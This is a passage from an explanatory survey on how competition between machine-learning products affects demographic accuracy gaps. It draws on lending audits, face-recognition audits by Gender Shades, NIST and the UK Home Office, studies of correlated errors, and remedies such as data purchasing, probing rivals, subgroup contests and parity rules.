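Holding a mortgage is a poor substitute for race, sex or age. Mortgage holders have already passed at least one lender's checks, so they may differ from other borrowers in ways that demographic groups don't. The records also cover only loans that Lending Club's investors funded, so they leave out deserving people the platform turned away.

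The experiments in the May 2025 version of the paper used this one dataset, simple models and two lenders. According to the slides for the published version, many more experiments support the findings, and the same conclusions hold for equalised odds and for demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates across groups, whether or not their members would repay.

### What an auditor has to collect

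An auditor can't calculate the market gap from each lender's miss rates for each group alone. If two lenders each miss 20% of deserving people in both groups, the gap could be anywhere from 0 to 20 points. To find the actual gap, the auditor needs joint outcomes, meaning a record of every lender's decision about the same person. The record must also include the person's group, whether they would repay, and which lenders they applied to.

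The auditor can use these records to count the deserving people in each group who received no offer. The auditor can then work out why the groups differ by comparing how strongly the lenders' errors are correlated in each group and what share of each group applied to both lenders.

The samples must be large, because few deserving people are refused everywhere. If 4% of deserving people in one group and 5% in the other are refused everywhere, an auditor would need about 6,700 deserving people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

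Separate audits can mislead in hiring too, because one employer's decisions affect who applies to the others. *Fair Machine Learning Under Partial Compliance* (Dai, Fazelpour and Lipton) simulates 50 employers, only some of which follow a fairness rule. In one setting, the demographic makeup of each employer's hires doesn't reveal which employers follow the rule.

*The Fair Lending Model* (2026) describes how US financial institutions test for discrimination, based on 35 interviews with engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. Practice varies widely between institutions, and supervisors' examinations strongly influence it. Supervisors could therefore be well placed to request joint outcomes, but examining one lender at a time won't produce them. Supervisors could instead submit the same past applications to every lender's predictor.

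The hardest information to get is whether the people whom every lender refused would have repaid, because they never had a loan. The auditor needs to count these people, and could use their record of paying rent or other bills as a rough guide. Lenders could also approve a small random sample of the applicants they would normally refuse. This would give direct evidence, but the lenders would lose money whenever one of those borrowers defaulted.

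## What do the gaps found in deployed classifiers show about competition?

Auditors have found large accuracy gaps between demographic groups in products that compete with one another. But competing products are usually least accurate for the same groups, whereas in the simulations, rivals favoured different groups. None of the audits isolates competition as a cause of the gaps.

An audit can show that two products favour different groups. To attribute this difference to competitive selection, we would also need to know who chose each product and whose data each vendor trained on. The audits contain almost no information about either.

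### Three products that did worst for darker-skinned women

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three products that label the person in a photograph as male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ offered them to software developers as online services. The test photographs were official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the study grouped the three lightest types as "lighter" and the three darkest as "darker". In April and May 2017, the products mislabelled these shares of each group:

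| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

All three products were least accurate for darker women, who appeared in 21% of the portraits but accounted for at least 61% of each product's errors. Switching products would have helped only partly, because even the best one for darker women misclassified about one in five of them. Poor photographs don't fully explain the gap. All three products also did worst for darker women in the South African portraits, which were similar in quality to the European ones and included people with a wide range of skin types.

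One sign of specialisation is that Face++ was the most accurate for darker men, while Microsoft was the most accurate for the other three groups. Face++ mislabelled about 2 of the 318 darker men and Microsoft about 19, a difference too large to put down to chance.

However, a person's sex is also the true label in this task, so specialisation by class looks the same as specialisation by sex. Face++ mislabelled 21.3% of all women and only 0.7% of all men, which suggests that it gave the label "male" more readily. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that the vendors chose the threshold between the two labels and gave customers no way to adjust it. The average of the accuracies for darker women and darker men is 86.6% for Microsoft and 82.4% for Face++. Face++'s lead among darker men is therefore weak evidence that it had learned more about darker faces.

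Buolamwini and Gebru included Face++ because earlier research had found that face recognition systems from Western and Asian countries tend to work better on their own populations. But none of their portraits came from an Asian country, so they couldn't test whether Face++ had an advantage there.

The vendors didn't disclose their training data. In two face datasets that researchers commonly used at the time, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people were lighter-skinned. If the vendors trained on similarly unbalanced collections, all three products could have been least accurate for darker-skinned women without any influence from competition. The customers were software developers, so the people in the photographs didn't choose the product.

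### What the vendors did after the audit

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested the products on the same portraits in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The new versions' error rates for darker-skinned women were 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower, and the gaps by sex and by skin type had narrowed.

Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Amazon's product mislabelled 31.4% of the darker women and Kairos's mislabelled 22.5%, about the same share as the first three products had in 2017.

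This suggests that a public comparison can make rivals improve for the same neglected group, which is the opposite of specialisation. A vendor has a commercial reason to close a gap once customers can see that a competitor's is smaller. But the comparison involves only five companies, and nobody had measured Amazon's and Kairos's products on these portraits in 2017, so we don't know whether they were improving too. Vendors could also have tuned their products to the portraits, which Buolamwini and Gebru had made available to download. In that case, the improvement for other darker-skinned women may have been smaller.

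### False matches and missed matches

Face recognition software decides whether two photographs show the same person. It makes a false match when it links photographs of two different people, and a missed match when it fails to link two photographs of one person. The rates of these errors are the class-conditional error rates for the labels "different people" and "same person". The system's owner sets a threshold for how similar two faces must be to count as a match. A higher threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones.

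Missed matches and false matches affect different people. Patrick Grother, who works on face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), said in NIST's 2019 announcement that a missed match might only mean having to try again to unlock a phone. A false match in a search of a large database can put an innocent person on a list for further investigation.

Competitive selection is more likely to act on missed matches than on false matches. Phone owners notice when their phone doesn't recognise them, and can buy another brand next time, but they are unlikely to find out that a stranger's face would also unlock it. In 2019, NIST found that demographic gaps were much larger for false matches than for missed ones, which fits this explanation. But the finding is weak evidence that users' choices closed the gaps in missed matches, because the two errors also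 have different technical causes.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which summarises its current results by group, reports that missed matches depend heavily on image quality, so poor lighting of dark skin or a camera at the wrong height for very tall or short people can create a gap. It also reports that gaps in false matches appear even with good photographs, and can arise when a group is under-represented in the training data.

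### Do face recognition vendors favour different groups?

The page's summary table, last updated in March 2025, covers algorithms that developers submit for testing. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that its overall false match rate is 3 in 100,000. It then compares photographs of different people who share the same sex, age group and region of birth.

The differences can be very large. In a June 2026 presentation, Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, gave these approximate false match rates for a 2023 algorithm from the company Innovatrics:

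| Group | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | 1 in 72 |

False matches were more than 200 times as common for the oldest Nigerian women as for young Polish men. Grother reports that false match rates vary by demographic group for most algorithms submitted since 2019.

Grother also compared 38 algorithms on searches of a database, with each threshold set so that about 1 in 500 searches for Eastern European women returned a false match. All but one returned false matches more often for East Asian women than for Eastern European women, and nearly all did so for West African women. In one example, the rate for East Asian women was about 1 in 16. So the algorithms mostly share the same weaknesses, although the size of the gap varies a good deal.

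The best evidence of specialisation is regional. Grother notes that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, although most algorithms have high rates on East Asian faces. But a Chinese developer may have had more photographs of Chinese people before it had any customers. The pattern shows that developers can favour different groups, but not that competition for users was the reason.

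NIST's table would allow a more systematic check. A common summary, the ratio of an algorithm's highest false match rate to its lowest, doesn't show which groups the algorithm favours, but NIST also publishes the ratio of the rate for people from East Asia to the rate for people from Eastern Europe. Ratios of 4 for one vendor and 0.25 for another would mean that the vendors favour opposite groups, while ratios of 4 and 20 would mean that both do worse for people from East Asia.

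Women generally have more false matches than men, but males can have more missed matches. In Grother's results, a Clearview AI algorithm missed 22.3% of males and 15.5% of females among people first photographed as young teenagers and searched for ten years later. Anyone who claims that face recognition favours one sex therefore has to specify the kind of error, and sometimes the age group.

The buyer's database also affects how many false matches each group gets. In an example of Grother's, a database holds 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The chance of a false match per comparison is 1 in 100,000 within the first group, 1 in 10 million within the second, and zero between the groups. If the operator searches for 1,000 people from each group who aren't in the database, it should expect 200 false matches in the first group and 8 in the second. Doubling the number of people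 from the first group in the database would double that group's expected false matches, even with the same algorithm.

### A police search tool chosen by the buyer

British police use face recognition to compare images from sources such as CCTV with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They run about 25,000 searches a month with an algorithm that the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, bought from the company Cognitec. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* (2025) summarises a test of the algorithm by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute.

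At the setting police used, the tool returned the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the database. The Home Office also acknowledged that, in a "limited set of circumstances", the tool was more likely to wrongly include people from some demographic groups. The technology news site DIGIT gives the false positive identification rates, meaning the share of searches for people not in the database that still return somebody:

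| Group | False positive identification rate | Expected false positives in 10,000 such searches |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | 5.5% | 550 |
| Asian people | 4.0% | 400 |
| White people | 0.04% | 4 |

Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance* reports that the facial recognition software's error rate for Black people was more than a hundred times its rate for white people. It also reports statistically significant differences between the sexes and between age groups. A trained operator and an investigating officer must check every possible match, so these rates measure software errors, not wrongful arrests.

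The people searched can't switch vendors, so competitive selection can't explain this gap through their choices. The police and the Home Office choose the tool and its settings, and they may want something different from the people searched. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police forces complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use the system they knew was biased. Pressure from customers can keep a gap open in this way, because a false match can look like a useful lead to the buyer while the person wrongly identified bears the risk.

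There was also little outside pressure at first. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had only just learned of the bias, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. Liberty Investigates reports that the bias had been known for more than a year.

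The Home Office has since bought another algorithm, which it says police can use at settings with no significant demographic variation. This suggests that face recognition doesn't have to produce such a large gap. The Home Office announced the purchase when it published the test results, so publishing them can't have caused the purchase, although the test itself may have.

Finding out whether vendors specialise in different groups requires tests of more than one vendor, and the National Physical Laboratory has tested software from several. It evaluated NEC's software for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police (National Physical Laboratory, 2023). It later tested an Idemia algorithm intended for a new national service (Home Office, *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm*, 2025) and a live facial recognition system from Corsight (Science and Technology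 in Policing, *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*).

The Home Office notes that the NEC and Cognitec tests used similar but not identical methods and data, so a difference in their results might not come from the algorithms. Running every vendor's algorithm on the same photographs and database would remove that problem.

### When every product fails the same person

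*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) measured how often competing products all get the same case wrong. It used an earlier audit that ran commercial products on eleven datasets every year from 2020 to 2022. For each task, three products from companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM labelled the same records.

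On every dataset, all three products failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The last column here multiplies the three error rates to give the independent figure:

| Task and dataset | Error rates of the three products | All three wrong | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in faces (RAFDB) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 15.2% | 3.8% |
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 12.9% | 2.7% |
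| Sentiment of text (YELP) | 4.3%, 11.1%, 48.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Sentiment of text (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 6.5% | 0.3% |

If products had specialised strongly in different records, one would tend to be right where another was wrong, so they would fail together less often than if their errors were independent. These products failed together more often than that. But some records may be hard for any product, which could hide specialisation. For example, two speech products could be more accurate on different accents and still both fail on the same noisy recordings.

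Toups and colleagues found some support for this explanation. In one dataset of faces, the products were more likely to fail together on images when human annotators disagreed about the emotion shown, though they also failed together on some images that nearly all annotators labeled the same way. In a simple model with "easy" and "hard" records, about a quarter of the records would need error rates around 3.5 times the average to reproduce the results. The products may also share training data or components, but Toups and colleagues couldn't test this because the companies disclose too little.

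The products' improvements over time are more informative about competition. Toups and colleagues looked at every case in which a product's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point in a year. On average, records that both rivals also got wrong made up 27% of the errors the product could have corrected, but only about 10% of its improvement. We might have expected vendors to improve most on these records, since a product gains most from being right where its rivals are wrong.

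Amazon's improvement on WAIMAI between 2020 and 2021 is an extreme example. Its new version corrected 78 records that all three products had got wrong, but it also made new mistakes on 78 records that both rivals already got wrong, so the number of records that every product failed on didn't fall. Nearly two thirds of the corrections were on records that both rivals already labelled correctly.

This is evidence against the idea that these vendors quickly find and serve people their rivals neglect. It isn't decisive, because the hardest records may take more effort to fix. The study also measured products on fixed datasets and had no information on who bought each one or whether the vendors learned from their customers.

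The analysis compares demographic groups in only one dataset, a set of 656 photographs of skin lesions that two medical models classified as malignant or benign. Both models were wrong 8.2 percentage points more often than they would be if their errors were independent for people with the darkest skin, and 1.5 points less often for people with the lightest skin. For two dermatologists who assessed the same photographs, this difference from independence didn't vary significantly with skin tone.

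People with darker skin would therefore have gained less from a second opinion by the other model. Comparing each model's average accuracy would miss this disadvantage, as it would in the market of fair lenders that make correlated mistakes. The estimate is imprecise, though, because the three skin-tone categories average only about 219 photographs each. It also comes from two research models, and there is no evidence that patients chose between them.

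Language models show a similar overlap. Kim and colleagues found that when two models got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. But comparing models on a common set of questions can't show whether they serve women, speakers of a particular dialect or people from a particular background equally well. For that, a study would need to give every model the same task as phrased by users from different groups, and score the answers separately for each group. If all the models did worse with the same dialect, its speakers would gain little from switching models. If different models did best with different dialects, that would suggest specialisation, but wouldn't prove that competition caused it.

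### Data that would test the mechanism

A convincing test of whether competition caused these gaps needs repeated measurements of several products on the same people, along with records of who chose each product and which users' data each vendor trained on. Existing audits provide some of the measurements but neither kind of record.

Voice assistants would be a good case to study, because people choose between them and notice when one misunderstands them. Researchers could recruit speakers from two accent groups, test every new version of each assistant on their speech, and record which assistant each speaker uses. They could then check whether speakers leave an assistant that misunderstands them, and whether the assistant they switch to then improves more for their accent than its rivals do.

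The vendors would have to train a second version of each assistant on the same number of recordings from randomly chosen speakers, as in the no-competition baseline. To show specialisation, the researchers would also need to find a rival assistant that had improved more for the other accent group.

Researchers could study how buyers' choices affect face recognition without running an experiment, because NIST tests successive algorithms from the same developers over many years. They could check whether a vendor's error rates change after it wins a contract in a new country. For example, two vendors might both have a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 for Kenyan women. One then wins a Kenyan contract and trains on the resulting photographs. Its rate falls to 1 in 4,000, while its rival's falls to 1 in 2,000. If the two vendors had been improving at the same pace before the contract, the contract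 would plausibly explain the extra halving.

Researchers would need to know the terms of the contract, because many buyers may not let a vendor train on their photographs. They would also have to check that the winning vendor hadn't already collected more Kenyan photographs to win the contract. Even a clear result would show only that vendors specialise in the populations their buyers serve, not that the people in the photographs had chosen the more accurate product.

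## What reduces the disparity?

Most of the evidence on remedies comes from theory and simulation. The exceptions are a contest among students and a change that Meta made to its advertising system, and neither involved predictors competing for users. Some remedies make a specialised predictor more accurate for the whole population, while others raise the accuracy that a particular group receives. Improving one of these measures can worsen the other.

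### More seed data, or better balanced seed data

A firm that collects more records before launch starts out differing less from its rivals by chance, which should raise its population accuracy. This is an expensive way to reach a small group, because a group that makes up 1% of the population requires about 300 random records.

Recruiting from each group separately takes fewer records than random sampling. With 300 records, a firm could include 50 people from a group that makes up 1% of the population, while a random sample would contain about three. But the firm has to know who belongs to the group, and it needs variety within the group. Data on 50 low-earning women would do little to help a predictor recognise high-earning women.

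The theory of Ginart and colleagues suggests that seed data protect nearest-neighbour models better than linear ones. For some populations, competition must raise the average error by at least a fraction that depends on the number of seed records, s. For linear regression, this minimum is 1/(7,056·s^1.5). For two nearest-neighbour predictors, it includes the factor (8/(9√s))^(s/2), which shrinks much faster because s is also in the exponent. At α = 2, both minimums are about 0.00045% with 10 seed records. With 100, the minimum for linear regression is 32 times smaller and the one for nearest-neighbour predictors is practically zero.

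A likely reason is that a nearest-neighbour model goes wrong only where its seed data are misleading, and the chance of a misleading majority falls exponentially as the sample grows. A linear model estimates its weights from all its records at once, and halving the error in those estimates takes about four times as many records. The comparison is only suggestive, because both figures are minimum penalties rather than typical ones, and one counts wrong labels while the other measures squared error.

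Even a fairly large seed sample may not prevent specialisation. Kwon and colleagues gave each predictor between 50 and 200 seed records, depending on the dataset, whereas Ginart's competitions on Adult used three. Two of Kwon's 18 predictors on Adult still specialised strongly in one income class. Seed data also matter less as a predictor gains users, since 100 seed records are only a sixth of its data once it has won 500 users.

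### Buying data from people who would choose a rival

A firm can also pay for records that it wouldn't get through competition. In an example from Kwon and colleagues, a car insurer with few records of new drivers in their thirties offers them a discount and learns from the customers it attracts.

When each predictor on the Adult dataset could buy up to 400 records, no predictor still specialized in one income class, and all 18 had similar accuracy on each class. But buying records costs money, and as described earlier, the accuracy users receive often falls as predictors become more alike.

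The buying rule could also miss the people who most need better predictions. Each predictor offered to buy data only when it was uncertain, which on a two-label task meant giving the less likely label a probability of at least about 5%. A predictor with no records from a small group may confidently give everyone in that group the majority's label, and so never offer to buy their data. Buying random records from each group would avoid this problem. The study reports specialisation by class, so it doesn't show whether purchases narrow gaps between men and women.

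### Probing rival models

*Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* proposes a method called probing, in which a firm learns from its rivals' predictions instead of from their users. The firm needs the features of people across the whole population, but not their true labels. It proceeds in four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of people from the whole population, including the kinds of people who rarely choose the service.
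2. Submit their features to one or more rivals. If several rivals answer, take the median.
3. Store each person's features with the rivals' answer in place of the true label.
4. Train as usual on the users who choose the service, but in every round also take a training step on a stored example, scaled by a weight p.

At p = 0, the firm learns only from its own users. A higher p gives more influence to the people it doesn't serve. The firm queries its rivals only once, before the competition starts.

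In the earlier example of overspecialisation, learner 1 served only group A and had an average squared error of 200 on the whole population. Suppose it probes at p = 0.5, asking each person's usual service for a prediction. Learner 2 supplies the right answer for group B, and learner 1's error on the whole population falls to 0.02. But its squared error for its own users, group A, rises from 0 to 0.04. A firm that cares mainly about its existing users would therefore choose a smaller p.

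The main test again used the five learners and the Alabama census data. One learner probed by querying the service each person preferred. Its population accuracy rose from about 60% without probing to about 78% at p = 0.8, close to the 79% of a model trained on everyone's data. The test set held only about 380 people, so the standard error is roughly 2 points, which is small compared with the 18-point gain but too large to distinguish 78% from 79%.

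The learners needed few queries. In runs with p at 0.5 or 1, average accuracy was about 68% with 5 queries, 78% with 50 and 79% with 100. The learners were logistic regressions with 16 features, and a larger model would probably need many more examples.

Probing works only if the rivals' answers are good. The paper's limit on the learner's final error includes the average squared error of those answers, so it guarantees little when the rivals are often wrong. The paper describes four situations in which the answers are reliable:

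| What the firm knows | Whom it asks | What has to be true of the rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its rivals | All of them, taking the median | More than half are accurate for everyone |
| Which rival is the market leader | The leader | The leader is accurate for everyone |
| A promising subset of rivals | That subset, taking the median | More than half of the subset are accurate for everyone |
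| Which service each person prefers | The preferred service | Each service has learned to predict well for the people who prefer it |

The last situation is the most useful for a market of specialists, because no single rival has to be good for everyone. In simulations on the census data, two of the other situations gave similar gains, from about 55% to 75% when the learner queried a market leader and from 52% to 77% when it used the median of all its peers.

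But if three of five rivals label every high-earning woman without a degree a low earner, the median is wrong too, and the firm trains on the error. More queries wouldn't help, and neither would querying these women's preferred services if those are also wrong about them. In the experiments, most of the gain survived when some queries went to a random rival instead of the preferred one, but that is a milder problem than most rivals being wrong about the same people.

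Like the paper's other experiments, these don't compare men with women or one racial group with another. Probing would probably make predictors more alike, as buying data does, so a gain in population accuracy might not raise the accuracy users receive.

### Launching services for people whom the existing ones serve badly

A company that plans several services can design them for different needs from the start. In *Initializing Services in Interactive ML Systems for Diverse Users*, the company builds its first service around a randomly chosen user and observes how badly that service suits everyone else. It then picks a second user at random, with probability proportional to each user's current loss, and builds the next service around that user. It repeats this until it has built all the planned services.

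In the earlier market, groups of 45%, 45% and 10% need the predictions 0, 1 and 5, and the small group fares badly if it has to share a service. If the first service predicts 0, the squared loss is 1 for each member of the second group and 25 for each member of the small group, so the next service goes to the small group 85% of the time. Over all possible first picks, the small group gets its own service 83% of the time, compared with 19% if the company picked two users uniformly at random.

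A fair version of the method divides each person's chance by the size of their demographic group, which would raise the 85% to 96%. The paper proves that both versions come within a limited factor of the best possible result. The fair version's result is measured by the average loss of the worst-off group, and its factor grows with the number of groups.

The paper tested the methods on 2021 US census data on commute times in 7,025 areas, averaging results over 500 starts. The two versions had the lowest average loss and the lowest loss for the worst-off demographic group, although the paper plots these results without stating the differences. Always building for the worst-served area worked well for the first few services but did worse than random choice as the number of services grew.

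The method assumes that one provider controls every service and can measure every user's loss. Rival firms don't coordinate like this. A new entrant could still build a service for people whom existing ones serve poorly, but if that group is small, serving it might not be worthwhile.

### Training for the worst-served group

Most learning algorithms minimise average error, so a small group has little influence on the result. A firm can instead minimise the error of whichever group has the highest error. Take the earlier service with 90% of users who need the prediction 0 and 10% who need 1:

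| What the firm minimises | Prediction | Squared error for the majority | Squared error for the minority | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Highest group error | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The minority's error falls by more than two thirds, but the average error almost triples. The trade-off is better when a more flexible model can fit both groups.

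In a competitive market, the firm has to measure each group's error on a sample of the whole population, because its own users' records could lead it to focus on the wrong group. Training also can't make up for poor features. Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2024) point out in *Diversified Ensembling* that if even the best possible model is much less accurate for one group, the firm may need different features or more data.

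### Contests that reward finding a badly served subgroup

A firm may not know which groups its model serves badly. Globus-Harris and colleagues tested a contest in which outsiders look for them. Each entry contains a rule that defines a group and a model that predicts better for that group than the current shared model does. The organiser tests the entry on hidden records and accepts it if

(group's share of the population) × (fall in the group's average error) > threshold

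Members of the group then get their predictions from the new model, and everyone else's predictions stay the same. Groups can overlap, so an update for graduates might worsen predictions for women, whom an earlier update had helped. A repair step checks for this and returns the affected group to the version that worked best for it.

The design could combine a market's specialized models into one service. If one firm's model were more accurate for women and another's for men, the shared model could send each person to the more accurate one, so users wouldn't have to work out which to choose. But rival firms would have to be willing to submit their models.

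In the spring of 2023, 139 university students in 45 teams spent about a month improving a shared model of personal income. The data covered 485,906 people in the southern United States with incomes of up to $100,000. Teams earned points for reducing the shared model's overall error. Each team also had its own model, built only from its own entries, which made it possible to compare the pooled work with each team's work.

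Eleven teams had a total of 20 updates accepted. The shared model had lower error than every team's own model, but only about 0.01% lower than the best team's. The contest therefore provides good evidence that people will search for different subgroups, but little evidence that pooling their work makes predictions much better. The comparison uses overall error, so it doesn't show how much accuracy improved for women or any racial group.

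Students often chose groups that they expected to face pay discrimination. Of the entries that used sex to define a group, 96% targeted women. Entries succeeded more often when the group was picked by hand (25.8%) than when an algorithm found it (13.6%). One team used a brute-force program to submit 3,137 entries, which delayed everyone else's, so Globus-Harris and colleagues recommend a daily limit.

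The acceptance rule also favours large groups. Suppose an update must raise overall accuracy by 0.1 points. If it helps only one group, it must raise that group's accuracy by 1 point if the group makes up 10% of the data, and by 10 points if it makes up 1%. A lower threshold would help small groups, but when the contest was rerun with lower thresholds, the model began to fit chance patterns in the validation data. A contest meant to help small groups could use more test records from those groups and reward the gain within each group.

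### Helping people choose

Some groups could already get accurate predictions if their members knew which service to use. In the earlier example, women who chose at random received 75% accuracy, but would have received 90% if they had all used the service that was more accurate for women. Publishing each service's accuracy by group would give them that information without changing any model.

Ginart and colleagues found in simulations that users consistently received higher accuracy when they were better at choosing between predictors, though they didn't test the effect of publishing accuracy figures. But greater selectivity also makes predictors specialise more, which is a problem for anyone who can't switch.

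### When a rule makes groups equal by levelling down

A parity rule requires some outcome to be equal across groups. A firm can comply by improving the outcome for the group that is behind or by worsening it for the group that is ahead. Worsening it without helping anyone in the other group is called levelling down. For example, a predictor that is right for 90% of men and 60% of women would satisfy an equal-accuracy rule if its accuracy for men fell to 60%.

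Competition for advertising space shows why a firm might respond this way. Suppose a job advertiser values every thousand views at $12. It can buy 100,000 views by men at $5 per thousand and 50,000 views by women at $10 per thousand. Further views by women cost $20 per thousand because other advertisers also want to reach them. The advertiser therefore buys 100,000 views by men and 50,000 by women.

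Suppose a rule now requires equal numbers of views by men and women. For every thousand views by men that the advertiser keeps beyond the first 50,000, it must add a thousand by women. These 2,000 views cost $25 and are worth $24, so the advertiser cuts the views by men to 50,000. Men see fewer job ads, and women see no more than before. If the additional views by women cost $15 per thousand, the 2,000 views would cost only $20, and the advertiser would buy 100,000 views for each sex, doubling the number by women.

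Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues (*Fairness in Online Ad Delivery*, 2024) found in simulations that when one group costs more to reach, parity is likely to make the better-off group worse off instead of helping the other group.

Meta has put a parity target into practice. As a result of its 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, it changed how it delivers housing ads, to bring the demographic mix of people who see an ad closer to the mix of those eligible to see it. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the change as the first of its kind. According to *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025), an explainer from the US non-profit Upturn, Meta could meet its compliance targets by levelling down. That is a weakness in the targets, but it doesn't prove that Meta has met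 them that way.

*Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions* (2019) presents an auction that balances an ad's exposure across groups, and reports that even perfect balance reduced the platform's revenue only slightly. But revenue doesn't measure whether any group saw more ads, so a regulator would also need the number of views in each group before and after the change.

Another parity rule requires approved people to be equally likely to deserve approval in every group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) explains that the most profitable way to comply can be to approve one group's least promising members and refuse its most promising.

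A regulator could guard against levelling down by setting a minimum accuracy for every group, or by judging firms on their worst-group accuracy. A firm can't do better on either measure just by making its predictions worse for the group that is ahead. The regulator would still have to account for rival firms, since a correction that looks fair at one lender can widen the gap across the market.

### Choosing a remedy

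A remedy for one problem can aggravate another. Suppose two lenders each refuse 20% of deserving applicants and make independent errors, so 4% of deserving applicants get no offer. If probing or data purchases cut each lender's miss rate to 15% but made the two lenders' errors identical, 15% would get no offer. Correlated refusals therefore call for a second assessment whose errors are independent of the first, even if it is no more accurate. The choice of remedy depends on the problem:

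| Problem | Remedy | Measure it should improve | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specialised predictor | Probe accurate rivals, or buy random records from people who would choose a rival | Population accuracy | Predictors become more alike, which can lower the accuracy users receive |
| An uninformed group | Publish accuracy by group, or send each person to the best model automatically | Accuracy received | More selective users strengthen specialisation, and automatic routing needs rivals to share their models |
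| A group no one serves | Collect records from the group directly, then train or launch a service for it | Best available accuracy for the group | The group may be too small to repay the cost, and more records can't make up for poor features |
| Correlated refusals | Give refused applicants a second assessment with independent errors | Deserving people's chance of at least one offer | Lenders approve more people who will default |
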